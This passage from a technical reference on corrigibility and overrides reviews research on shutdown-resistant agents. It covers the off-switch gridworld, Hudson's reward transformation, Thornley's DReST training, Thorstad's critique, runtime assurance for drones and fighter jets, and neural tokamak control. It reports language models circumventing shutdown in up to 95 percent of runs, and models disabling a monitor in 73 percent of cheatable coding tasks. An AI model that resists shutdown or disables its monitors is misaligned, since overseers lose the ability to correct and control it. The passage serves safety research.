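| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs produced the same policies. An agent that completed the task in both places would average 1.8, so the evolution strategy found the best policy by behaving well only under supervision. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four, despite their very poor scores, because they exploit the flaw visibly, so someone can fix it.

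Over 15 runs in a version of DeepMind's off-switch grid, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa typically left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Virtual Sarsa became less reliable near the end of training, probably because a fixed learning rate made the training unstable.

Another grid shows a drawback of this indifference. There the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random and the goal becomes hard to reach. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while the two that had disabled the switch did not. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. A designer can get the right behavior in both cases by having the agent learn from the action carried out when an operator overrides it, but from the action it intended when damage changes its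 movement. The agent then treats the failed movement as a fact about the world.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Corrigible agents accept shutdown and other corrections. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Hudson objects that their approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Hudson changes the reward instead of the learning rule.

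The difficulty is that the obvious rewards backfire. If designers punish an agent for refusing shutdown, it has a reason to block the signal before it arrives. If they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to trigger the signal. Hudson's first step is to let the agent refuse at no cost, which makes it pointless to spend effort on blocking the signal. The second is to pay the agent, for each action, what it would expect to earn under the original goal if it refused, whether or not it does refuse. It also gets a small bonus δ for accepting:

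reward for action a = Q(s, a, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts

The agent receives this at once and cares about nothing later, so it doesn't need to stay switched on to collect.

In Hudson's grid, reaching the goal is worth 32, and each move multiplies later rewards by 0.95. A tile on the way triggers a shutdown request with 90 percent probability, and δ is 8. Suppose the direct route takes 10 moves, and pressing the button that blocks the request adds 4 moves.

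| Route | Original, refuses | Original, accepts | Transformed, refuses | Transformed, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.2 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 27.2 |
| By way of the button | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best to go directly and refuse, or to press the button if it cannot refuse. Under the transformed goal, it does best to go directly and accept.

The experiment had two such tiles, one for the operators' official channel and one for an unofficial channel, each with its own button. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial tile but accept shutdown from the official one. Hudson trained each version 64 times. When both tiles were active, the transformed agent accepted an official shutdown in 57 of 64 runs, or 89 percent. The signal came only 90 percent of the time, so this is about as high as possible. An ordinary actor-critic agent, in the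 same family as A2C, accepted in 4 runs and refused in 50. A large reward for shutting down raised acceptances to only 6. Agents that had no way to refuse never accepted, and 40 of the 64 pressed the official channel's button. When the unofficial tile was already disabled, the transformed agent accepted in 59 of 64 runs.

In a second grid, an agent picks fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes it avoid unripe fruit. In a version with plenty of fruit, the transformed agent accepted an update in 98 percent of episodes, compared with 5 percent for the ordinary agent. An agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to leave supervised fruit alone. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation, but the agent often passed up ripe fruit to get updated, the seeking behavior that Orseau and Armstrong worried about.

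Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. On coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, they then disabled a monitor in 1 percent of cases, down from 73 percent. Because the goal was given as an instruction, this result shows that the models could follow it, but provides little evidence about whether training would instil it.

Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage an action that blocks updates without reducing the agent's reward, so operators have to make sure that tampering with the channel always reduces it. In a large task, the agent also has to predict the value of refusing an update, and errors in those predictions make the scheme less reliable.

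### No preference between a short run and a long one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents that have no preference about how long they run. Under his condition, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), an agent can prefer one ten-hour trajectory (everything that happens up to shutdown) to another, but has no preference between any ten-hour trajectory and any twenty-hour one.

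"Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Lacking a preference isn't quite the same as valuing the two equally, because an agent that valued them equally would choose the longer run as soon as someone improved it slightly, while a POST agent would still choose at random.

Together with some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality. A neutral agent never accepts a worse result at every possible run length just to make one length more likely. Resisting shutdown usually takes time or resources, which makes the work worse however long the agent runs, so a neutral agent wouldn't do it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares a neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any given moment.

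To train such agents, the researchers use a reward called DReST. The agent goes through the same task many times, 32 in the experiments, without remembering its earlier runs. On run i the reward is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins collected, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is 0.9. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2, and pressing a button extends the run and brings a coin worth 4 within reach. Collecting the best coin gives c/m = 1 in both cases, so the larger coin gives the agent no reason to choose the long run. If the first ten runs were all long, collecting the best coin in the eleventh earns a reward of 0.9^5, or 0.59, if that run is long, and 0.9^−5, or 1.69, if it is short. The agent can't alternate between lengths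 because it doesn't remember its earlier runs. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

Thornley and colleagues first tried this on simple gridworld agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured randomness on a scale where always choosing the same length scores 0 and an even split between two lengths scores 1. DReST agents scored about 0.75 and ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74 percent of what was available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 percent for ordinary agents. This may be because choosing at random kept them from memorizing the training grids.

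The researchers then turned to language models. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused their first results, so they repeated the work with larger models. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the new figures. The models were trained on simple choices between an early and a late shutdown, but the main test offered gambles. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 65 percent chance of early shutdown, which would give it a score of 3, and a 35 percent chance of late shutdown, which would give it a 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25 and 75 percent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent declines because the brief would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted lower scores to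 influence shutdown.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate for every model. More random answers can't fully explain this, since randomness alone couldn't push a rate below 50 percent. When influencing shutdown improved the work at a given length, the DReST models still did it at least 95 percent of the time. The training moves models only part of the way towards neutrality, since two thirds or more of the answers on the main test still paid to change the time of shutdown.

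Hudson raises a different objection, that an agent that ignores how likely each length is may prepare for a one-in-a-million failure of the shutdown command as if it were certain. But Cullen and colleagues say a neutral agent needn't weight all lengths equally, which might reduce the problem.

### Whether trained agents will resist at all

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical paper from June, Thorstad (2026) questions whether there is good reason to expect the behavior that these methods are meant to prevent. Thorstad questions the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions are about to cause an existential catastrophe. This claim is stronger than the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, which Thorstad doesn't deny.

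*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) offers one argument for that claim, in the form of a theorem. It covers an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or move on to states that it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of one of the recurring states makes shutdown no longer best, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. Each recurring state allows a different swap, so with 99 of them, there are at least 99 reward functions that make carrying on the best choice for every one that makes shutdown best. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these reward functions, it will choose shutdown at most 1 percent of the time.

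Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because networks learn general concepts in training that affect their behavior in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. Similarly, a model with experience of shutdown requests may well comply with a new one. The theorem's defenders can answer that the general lesson needn't be the intended one. An agent from DeepMind's off-switch grid could just as well have learned that buttons which prevent interruptions are worth pressing. On that reply, the outcome depends on what the agent experienced in training, which is roughly Thorstad's point as well.

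In a second theorem, Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its off button from being pressed whenever it prefers to carry on. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. For example, suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, while reducing the chance to 10 percent has an expected value of 9.4.

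Thorstad replies that the agent should take an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. If it now sees a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −100 and a 90 percent chance of a gain worth 10, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, and it will prefer shutdown. An agent that respects people's wishes may also avoid tampering with the button after someone has asked it to stop.

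The best answer to this is that the −100 has to come from the agent's own goals. An agent that didn't care about the disaster would learn from the request only that somebody was about to interfere. Thornley's proposal is meant as a failsafe for agents whose goals have turned out wrong, so it can't rely on their caring about the right things. Thorstad responds that an agent can have imperfect goals without completely disregarding an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. He thinks anyone who expects such disregard from AI has to argue for it, and he finds that the theorems don't provide that argument.

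The experimental evidence is just as open to dispute. Thorstad discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow it cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the task was harmless and the problem mostly confined to one model, and that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how or why to comply. A defender of the worry could reply that a safeguard is weak if it depends on the wording of a prompt. Even when Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it resisted in 2 percent of runs.

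The gridworld experiments don't depend on either theorem. Hudson's ordinary agent avoided shutdown in most runs because shutdown had reduced its reward in training. But it had no concept of a request or of a reason for one, so its behavior doesn't show how a system with those concepts would respond.

Thorstad's last objection is that a POST agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, however much more it could achieve in the long one. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 1,000, the agent collects about 500 on average. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the score compares it only with other runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense. They reply that companies can give agents tasks whose length the agent can't affect, and that where the length is uncertain, a neutral agent still does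 its best at every length. It gives up only what it could have gained by making a sacrifice to change the odds, which for the legal brief was 0.4 points out of 5.5. They have not yet measured that loss on realistic tasks.

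## A drone navigator that is overridden and then regains control

A remote pilot or a safety system may override a self-flying drone for a few seconds after detecting a danger that the drone's navigation policy missed. The policy then regains control. Unlike an agent that is still learning, it can't learn from an override to avoid the next one, because its weights no longer change. But if the policy is recurrent, its hidden state keeps changing during the override. Engineers at Cranfield University in England found in October 2026 that such a policy can fly worse afterwards, even if the override was safe.

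### A policy, a monitor and a fallback

In runtime assurance, simple, well-understood software supervises a controller that nobody has been able to verify. At each step, the unverified controller outputs a command and a monitor checks the state of the machine. A switching rule then either sends that command to the motors or gives control to a fallback controller.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous machines, and they have to design a new switching rule for each system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't need to match the policy's abilities. On a delivery drone, for example, the fallback only has to prevent a crash, not deliver the parcel.

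*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), explains that run time assurance is attractive for neural networks because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback. As a result, the argument doesn't get harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the policy.

The same arrangement can supervise a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

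### Switching in time

A fallback controller can only help if it takes over while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still prevent a collision from the present state, not just whether one has happened.

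For a drone flying straight at a wall, the distance it needs is:

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 3 metres before braking and 22.5 metres while braking, for a total of 25.5 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can fly another 1.5 metres between checks, so the rule should switch at 27 metres or more. If it switches at 20 metres, the drone hits the wall at about 7.4 metres per second. At twice the speed, the stopping distance rises to 96 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

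A larger margin protects against errors in these numbers but makes the fallback interfere more often. The developers of Auto GCAS had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that a recovery wouldn't bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

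After the switch, the fallback's behavior depends on which states are safe for the machine. A drone that can hover may stop in the air, but an airplane has to keep moving, so its fallback might fly it in circles.

### Switching back

Runtime assurance also needs a rule for when to return control to the policy. An "unlatched" system returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. This can cause chatter, in which control switches back and forth because the policy steers straight back towards the limit. A "latched" system keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. Auto GCAS holds its maneuver until the jet is on a collision-free course.

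In the traditional Simplex scheme, the fallback never returned control to the policy. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) noted that relatively little work had addressed this, and they proposed a way to return control and retrain the policy after its mistake.

Another option is to avoid a sudden switch. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands:

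command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The margin h measures how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the fallback took over now, and β sets how sharply the fallback's share of control rises as h falls. With β = 2, the fallback has 14 percent of the control when h is 1 and all of it when h is 0.

In September 2024, a human pilot tested the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, by deliberately flying at the limits. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the jet stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The system returned control whenever the pilot turned away from a limit. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell.

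That pilot knew which movements came from the system. A recurrent policy may have no way to tell.

### The Cranfield drone

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulation in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems). Their drone crosses a flat area of 20 by 20 metres to reach a destination while ten other aircraft move at 0.5 metres per second and change direction at random. The drone flies at a constant 1.5 metres per second and chooses a new turn rate, of up to 60 degrees per second, ten times a second.

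The drone can't brake, so any fallback has to steer. At full turn it flies in a circle with a radius of about 1.4 metres, and it collides if its center comes within 0.3 metres of another aircraft's center. If an aircraft approaches head-on and holds its course, a full turn started 2 metres away leaves about 0.7 metres between the centers, but a turn started 1 metre away is too late to avoid a collision.

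The policy receives the positions of at most three aircraft within 8 metres, refreshed every 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with some noise and occasional gaps. It receives the direction and distance of the destination for half a second, then goes without them for four seconds, in which the drone flies 6 metres. A policy without memory therefore has no information about where the destination is for most of the flight. Such a policy reached the destination about 10 percent of the time when trained on an easier version with only three other aircraft. A policy with a 64-unit LSTM passed 75 percent at every stage of training, from three aircraft up to ten.

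Both policies learned with PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy directly and limits the size of each change. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and a collision lost 30. Training also included overrides of up to two seconds, eventually in half of the flights, so the LSTM policy had plenty of experience with them before the tests began. The update gave the policy no direct credit or blame for commands it hadn't chosen, a precaution similar to those in the work on safe interruptibility.

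### Five supervisors and matched flights

The researchers wrote five programs, which they call supervisors, to take over from the policy.

| Supervisor | What it does | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | Avoids other aircraft and heads for the destination, using the same patchy information as the policy | A simple safety system on board |
| Oracular | Does the same with exact positions | A safety system on the ground with better data |
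| Max-separation | Turns away from the nearest aircraft and ignores the destination | A cautious remote pilot |
| Antagonistic | Steers away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft, but avoids an immediate collision | An attacker |
| Hold-heading | Flies straight on | A lost radio link |

They left hold-heading out of the training to see how the policy would cope with an unfamiliar supervisor.

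In the main tests, the team ran each flight twice, once with an override and once without, using the same starting positions and the same random numbers for the traffic. They discarded pairs in which either drone crashed during the override or within 1.5 seconds of handback, since the supervisor could have caused those crashes. They then counted "post-handback collisions", in which only the overridden drone crashed, and "lost successes", in which the overridden drone failed but the other reached the destination.

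Both measures count flights that an override made worse but not flights that it improved. Any change of course leads to different encounters, which may go well or badly by chance. If the policy failed one flight in five at random, and the outcome with an override were independent of the outcome without it, 16 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) would still count as lost successes. Differences between kinds of override are therefore better evidence than the rates themselves.

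Longer overrides generally did more harm. With the antagonistic supervisor, lost successes rose from 25 percent after a one-second override to 30 percent after a two-second override. With the handcrafted and hold-heading supervisors, they rose from 18–20 percent to 23 percent. The oracular supervisor did the least harm at both lengths.

Splitting an override into pieces reduced the damage:

| Overrides in one flight | Total time | Lost successes, percent |
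|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 30 |
| Two of 1 second | 2 seconds | 37 |
| One of 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 48 |
| Three of 1 second | 3 seconds | 35 |

The rate for a single two-second override is much higher here than in the comparison of supervisors, so the numbers should be compared only within each experiment. Conrad and colleagues think that breaks let the policy correct its memory. That is plausible, but breaks also let it correct its course. In two seconds, a supervisor can fly the drone 3 metres and turn it by 120 degrees, which could cause trouble even for a policy with a perfect memory.

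### The memory of a flight it did not choose

During an override, the LSTM keeps updating its hidden state, but its observations now result from the supervisor's turns. Each observation includes the drone's recent turns but not who chose them, so the input looks the same as if the policy had chosen them itself. Over two seconds, the policy receives 20 observations from a path it might never have taken.

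To find out what the hidden state contains, the researchers fitted linear probes to 250 undisturbed flights and tested them on 250 others. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always guessing the average would score about 0.

| What the probe reads | Score |
|---|---|
| The policy's next command | 0.91 |
| The drone's present position | 0.80–0.86 |
| Distance to the nearest aircraft now | 0.72 |
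| Position and nearest distance one second ago | 0.72–0.84 |
| Position and nearest distance three seconds ago | 0.55–0.64 |
| Nearest distance one second ahead | 0.70 |
| Nearest distance three seconds ahead | 0.69 |

The high score for the next command is expected, because the network computes that command from the hidden state. The results for past values are more informative, because those values are no longer in the input.

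After an override, the probes generally recovered less information. The team measured this from 1.5 to 6 seconds after the navigator regained control, so the drop wasn't just a brief disturbance. The drops were largest and most consistent for the next command and past events. They were smaller for present values, presumably because new observations help restore that information, whereas information about past events exists only in memory.

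A probe can also fail because the network still has the information but stores it differently. The team partly allowed for this by fitting separate probes to the flights with overrides. But a linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the researchers accept that lower scores don't prove the information is gone.

Flights with a worse memory problem failed more often. Across four groups of flights, sorted by how much the probe scores had dropped, the rate of lost successes rose from 39 percent in the group with the smallest drop to 54 percent in the group with the largest. The link remained after controlling for the drone's displacement, its heading error and the distance to the nearest aircraft at handback. But the rate was high even in the group with the smallest drop, so most of the failures must have had other causes, including chance.

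### Transplanting the hidden state

To test whether the altered memory causes collisions, which a correlation can't show, the researchers copied the LSTM's complete memory from the drone that had just been through a two-second override into its undisturbed twin at the same moment. They left the twin's position and current observation unchanged. Collisions after handback rose by 4.6 percent.

This is the study's best evidence that the memory itself can do harm. In the main comparison, 15 percent of pairs ended in a collision after handback. If the figure means percentage points, it is about a third of that, though the overrides came at different times in the two experiments. The remaining collisions would then come mostly from where the supervisor had left the drone.

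The transplant may also overstate the effect, because the transferred memory comes from a drone that has flown somewhere else and doesn't match the twin's position. After a real override, the memory and the position at least belong to the same flight. Researchers could check this by transplanting memory from another undisturbed drone that was equally far away. If collisions rose just as much, the mismatch would explain the increase, not the override.

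### Why the damage lasts

Conrad and colleagues tested whether the effects of a two-second override fade by themselves, as they might be expected to because an LSTM gradually forgets. When the network with the altered memory and the network with the undisturbed one received identical observations, the difference between their hidden states shrank steadily. The difference shrank much more slowly when each drone flew its own course.

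The paper's explanation is a feedback loop. The altered memory changes the next command, which changes the drone's path and so its next observation. That observation enters the memory and affects later commands, so the loop can keep creating new differences even as the original ones fade.

The one-number memory from the start of this reference keeps 90 percent of its value at each step, so with identical inputs a gap between two copies halves in about 6.6 steps. If the gap also changes the drone's path, and this adds 8 percent of the gap back through the next input, the gap shrinks by only 2 percent per step and takes about 34 steps to halve. If the path added back more than 10 percent, the gap would grow.

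Erasing the hidden state at handback, the obvious remedy, made post-handback collisions more frequent. It removes every trace of the override, but also everything the network had stored about the traffic and the destination, which may not reappear for another four seconds. The Sokoban network can probably rebuild much of its plan after a restart because it sees the whole board and the game doesn't advance until it moves. The drone sees only part of its surroundings at a time and can't pause while it rebuilds its memory.

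Freezing or blanking out the observations during the override didn't reliably help either. The tests didn't include restoring a memory snapshot from just before the override. That would remove the supervisor's flight from memory, but the policy would resume with information that was two seconds old.

### Telling the policy that it was overridden

The more successful remedy was to give the network two extra inputs. One is the command it proposed at the previous step. The other is a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that command and 0 if not. The flag doesn't identify the supervisor or the reason for the override, so a drone's software could easily provide it. The researchers built three networks that process these inputs separately from the ordinary observations before using them in different ways:

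- The *dual-feature* design puts the processed inputs side by side and feeds them into one LSTM.
- The *dual-memory* design has one LSTM for the flight and another for the override, and combines them only when choosing a command.
- The *gated* design uses the override inputs to scale and shift each feature of the observation before it reaches the LSTM. If a feature has a value of 2, for example, a scale of 0.1 with no shift turns it into 0.2, so it has little effect on the memory.

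With overrides at fixed times, the drone collided after handback in 15 percent of pairs with the ordinary LSTM and in 4 to 6 percent with the new designs. The rate of lost successes was 23 percent for the ordinary LSTM and 7 to 14 percent for the new designs. The new designs also flew at least as well as the ordinary policy without interruptions. The ordinary policy had trained with the same overrides, so that experience alone evidently wasn't enough. The comparison depends on few training runs, and two networks with the same design can turn out quite differently, so Conrad and colleagues recommend repeating it with more random seeds.

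Real safety systems don't intervene at fixed times. In a more realistic test, the max-separation supervisor could take over when another aircraft came within 2 metres. It gave control back once all other aircraft were more than 3 metres away, or after six seconds at most. The gap between the two distances helps prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

The benefits were less consistent here. When the supervisor took over only with some probability at each step, 47 percent of pairs were lost successes for the ordinary policy, compared with 24 to 38 percent for the new designs. When it always took over, lost successes made up about 24 percent of pairs for the dual-feature design and 29 percent for the gated one, but about 47 percent for the dual-memory design, which was hardly better than the ordinary policy. The researchers suggest that the override flag enters the dual-memory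 design too late, since it affects the choice of command but not what goes into the memory of the flight. The overrides served to prevent collisions, so the results also show that a supervisor can do its job and still leave the drone unable to complete its mission.

Finally, a person watched the drone on a map during 40 flights for each design and took over once per flight, either to avoid a collision or to steer towards the destination. Lost successes fell from about 65 percent with the ordinary policy to between 21 and 25 percent with the new ones. With 40 flights, a rate of 65 percent is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the same operator handled every flight and chose when to take over and for how long, so the overrides may not have been equally difficult for each design.

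### Overrides on real aircraft

The Cranfield drone exists only in a simulator, where it moves in two dimensions without wind. Real aircraft have flown with learned policies and ways to override them, but Conrad and colleagues see a gap in research on how an override affects a recurrent policy after the policy regains control.

Some of the experiments closest to this case used small drones. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a neural network and a runtime assurance filter controlled simulated spacecraft, and quadrotors in a laboratory followed the resulting paths. In some runs, the network and the filter also received the drones' measured positions, which exposed both to real disturbances.

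*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studies what happens when a filter corrects a learned policy, using a very small quadrotor called a Crazyflie. A policy can perform worse with a filter it never encountered in training, and including the filter in training improved performance. The Cranfield results suggest that a policy with memory may also need a signal that the correction took place.

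When machine-learning agents flew the X-62 fighter jet in practice dogfights, safety pilots on board could disengage them independently. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the jet is based, the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, so those flights provided no evidence about recovery from an emergency override. In April 2026, AI agents flew the same jet through 27 interceptions of airborne targets over eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. A companion program tested rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits that its users set.

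In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced flights of another modified F-16 in which the pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch. The switch is a safety feature, as the announcement says, but it also hands control back to the AI. If the agent has a hidden state, it matters whether that state kept updating while the pilot flew, and whether the agent receives a signal that the pilot was in control.

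Safety reviews can easily miss the handback, when the navigator regains control. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examined a hypothetical flight test in which a network would fly as a wingman with a safety pilot on board. The analysis starts when the crew activates the network and ends when they deactivate it and the pilot resumes control. Engineers could also cover the handback by adding matched flights like those at Cranfield, at least in a simulator, where they can repeat the same encounter with and without an override.

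## A controller that holds a fusion plasma, and a slower one that cools buildings

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei. Physicists hope to generate electricity by fusing those nuclei. In experiments at research tokamaks, neural networks have controlled the magnets directly, sending thousands of commands a second. Nobody can override such a controller by hand, because the plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds. Cutting the power doesn't leave the machine in a safe state either. The learned controllers that cool some data centres and other large buildings send a command only every five minutes, so people have time to step in.

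### Why a plasma needs constant correction

Coils around the ring create most of the magnetic field, and a large electric current in the plasma adds the rest. Parallel currents attract each other, so engineers can stretch the plasma vertically with coils above and below it. A tall plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts upwards, the upper coils pull harder and the lower coils pull less, which speeds up the drift. The metal walls slow the drift but can't stop it.

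While the displacement z is small, it grows exponentially:

z(t) = z_0 e^(γt)

Here z_0 is the initial displacement and γ is the growth rate. Learned controllers have handled growth rates of 150 and 1,400 per second. At 150 per second, the displacement doubles every 4.6 milliseconds and grows from 1 millimetre to 10 centimetres in about 31 milliseconds. At 1,400 per second, it doubles every 0.5 milliseconds and grows by the same amount in 3.3 milliseconds.

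### One network for nineteen coils

Conventional tokamak control needs several programs. One calculates coil currents in advance, others correct the plasma's position and current, and another estimates its shape, which sensors can't measure directly. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these programs with a single network. The team came from DeepMind and EPFL, a Swiss university, and used EPFL's tokamak, TCV.

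The network runs 10,000 times a second. Its inputs are readings from 34 loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 probes that measure the local field and 19 sensors for the coil currents, plus the targets for the plasma's shape and current. It outputs a voltage for each of the 19 coils. Signal processing and logging take up half of each 100-microsecond cycle, which leaves the network 50 microseconds. It is therefore small, with about 266,000 weights, and it has no hidden state.

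Training used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward and guide changes to the policy. The critic never runs on the machine, so it could be larger and slower than the policy. It contains an LSTM, which gives it memory. Critics without memory did worse, even one nearly five times as large. The researchers think a recurrent policy might remove some small, persistent errors, but it could also adapt too closely to the quirks of the simulator.

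A snapshot of this controller needs to include only the weights and the current targets. The effects of earlier commands remain in the plasma and the coils, whose state nobody can save and restore.

All the training took place in simulation, usually over one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. Each copy used slightly different values for properties such as the plasma's resistance, because operators don't know them exactly in a real pulse. If a simulated plasma broke an operating limit, the run ended with a large penalty. The team also used the reward to keep the network away from conditions that the simulator represents badly. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when a coil's current changes direction, so the network learned to raise the voltage at that point to push the current through.

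In the main test, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over to the network after 87 milliseconds. The network held the plasma current at 110 kiloamperes (kA), raised it to 150 kA, stretched the plasma until γ reached 150 per second, and moved it 10 centimetres vertically. It then brought the plasma back to its starting condition and lowered the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown. From 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, the typical error was 0.62 kA in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape. The researchers had aimed for 5 kA and 2 centimetres.

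In other pulses, the network held a plasma almost twice as tall as it was wide, with γ above 1,400 per second, and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. When its only targets were position and current, it produced a rounder plasma without the vertical instability, although nobody had specified this.

Degrave and colleagues don't guarantee that their controllers will avoid a sudden loss of the plasma. For machines that can't tolerate one, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic safety cutoff, much like the runtime assurance used on aircraft.

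### Straight from the sensors at DIII-D

DIII-D is a larger tokamak in San Diego. Its standard shape controller first reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements, then corrects any difference from the target. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) skipped the reconstruction by using a network that turns raw sensor readings into commands for 18 coils every 250 microseconds. The network takes over partway through a pulse, so the team could test it at the end of other researchers' experiments.

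In the first test, shot 201381, DIII-D's separate fast controller for vertical position stayed on. In shot 201382, the network controlled the plasma for three seconds, although its training runs had lasted at most one second. The team switched off the fast controller partway through, and the control quality stayed the same until the end. But the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. The plasma had a higher pressure than the reference case, and the network drove 15 percent less total current through the coils.

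Later versions did better. They trained on simulated plasmas whose temperature and density stayed constant, whereas the earlier ones had trained on plasmas that cooled during each run. Over 11 shots, the boundary was on average less than 1.2 centimetres from its target in most cases. The X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself and directs hot exhaust towards the wall, was often about 4 centimetres too high or too low. These statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, to leave out temporary disturbances, so they give little information about the moments just after the network takes over, which is when the Cranfield drone had trouble.

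### Working with missing sensors

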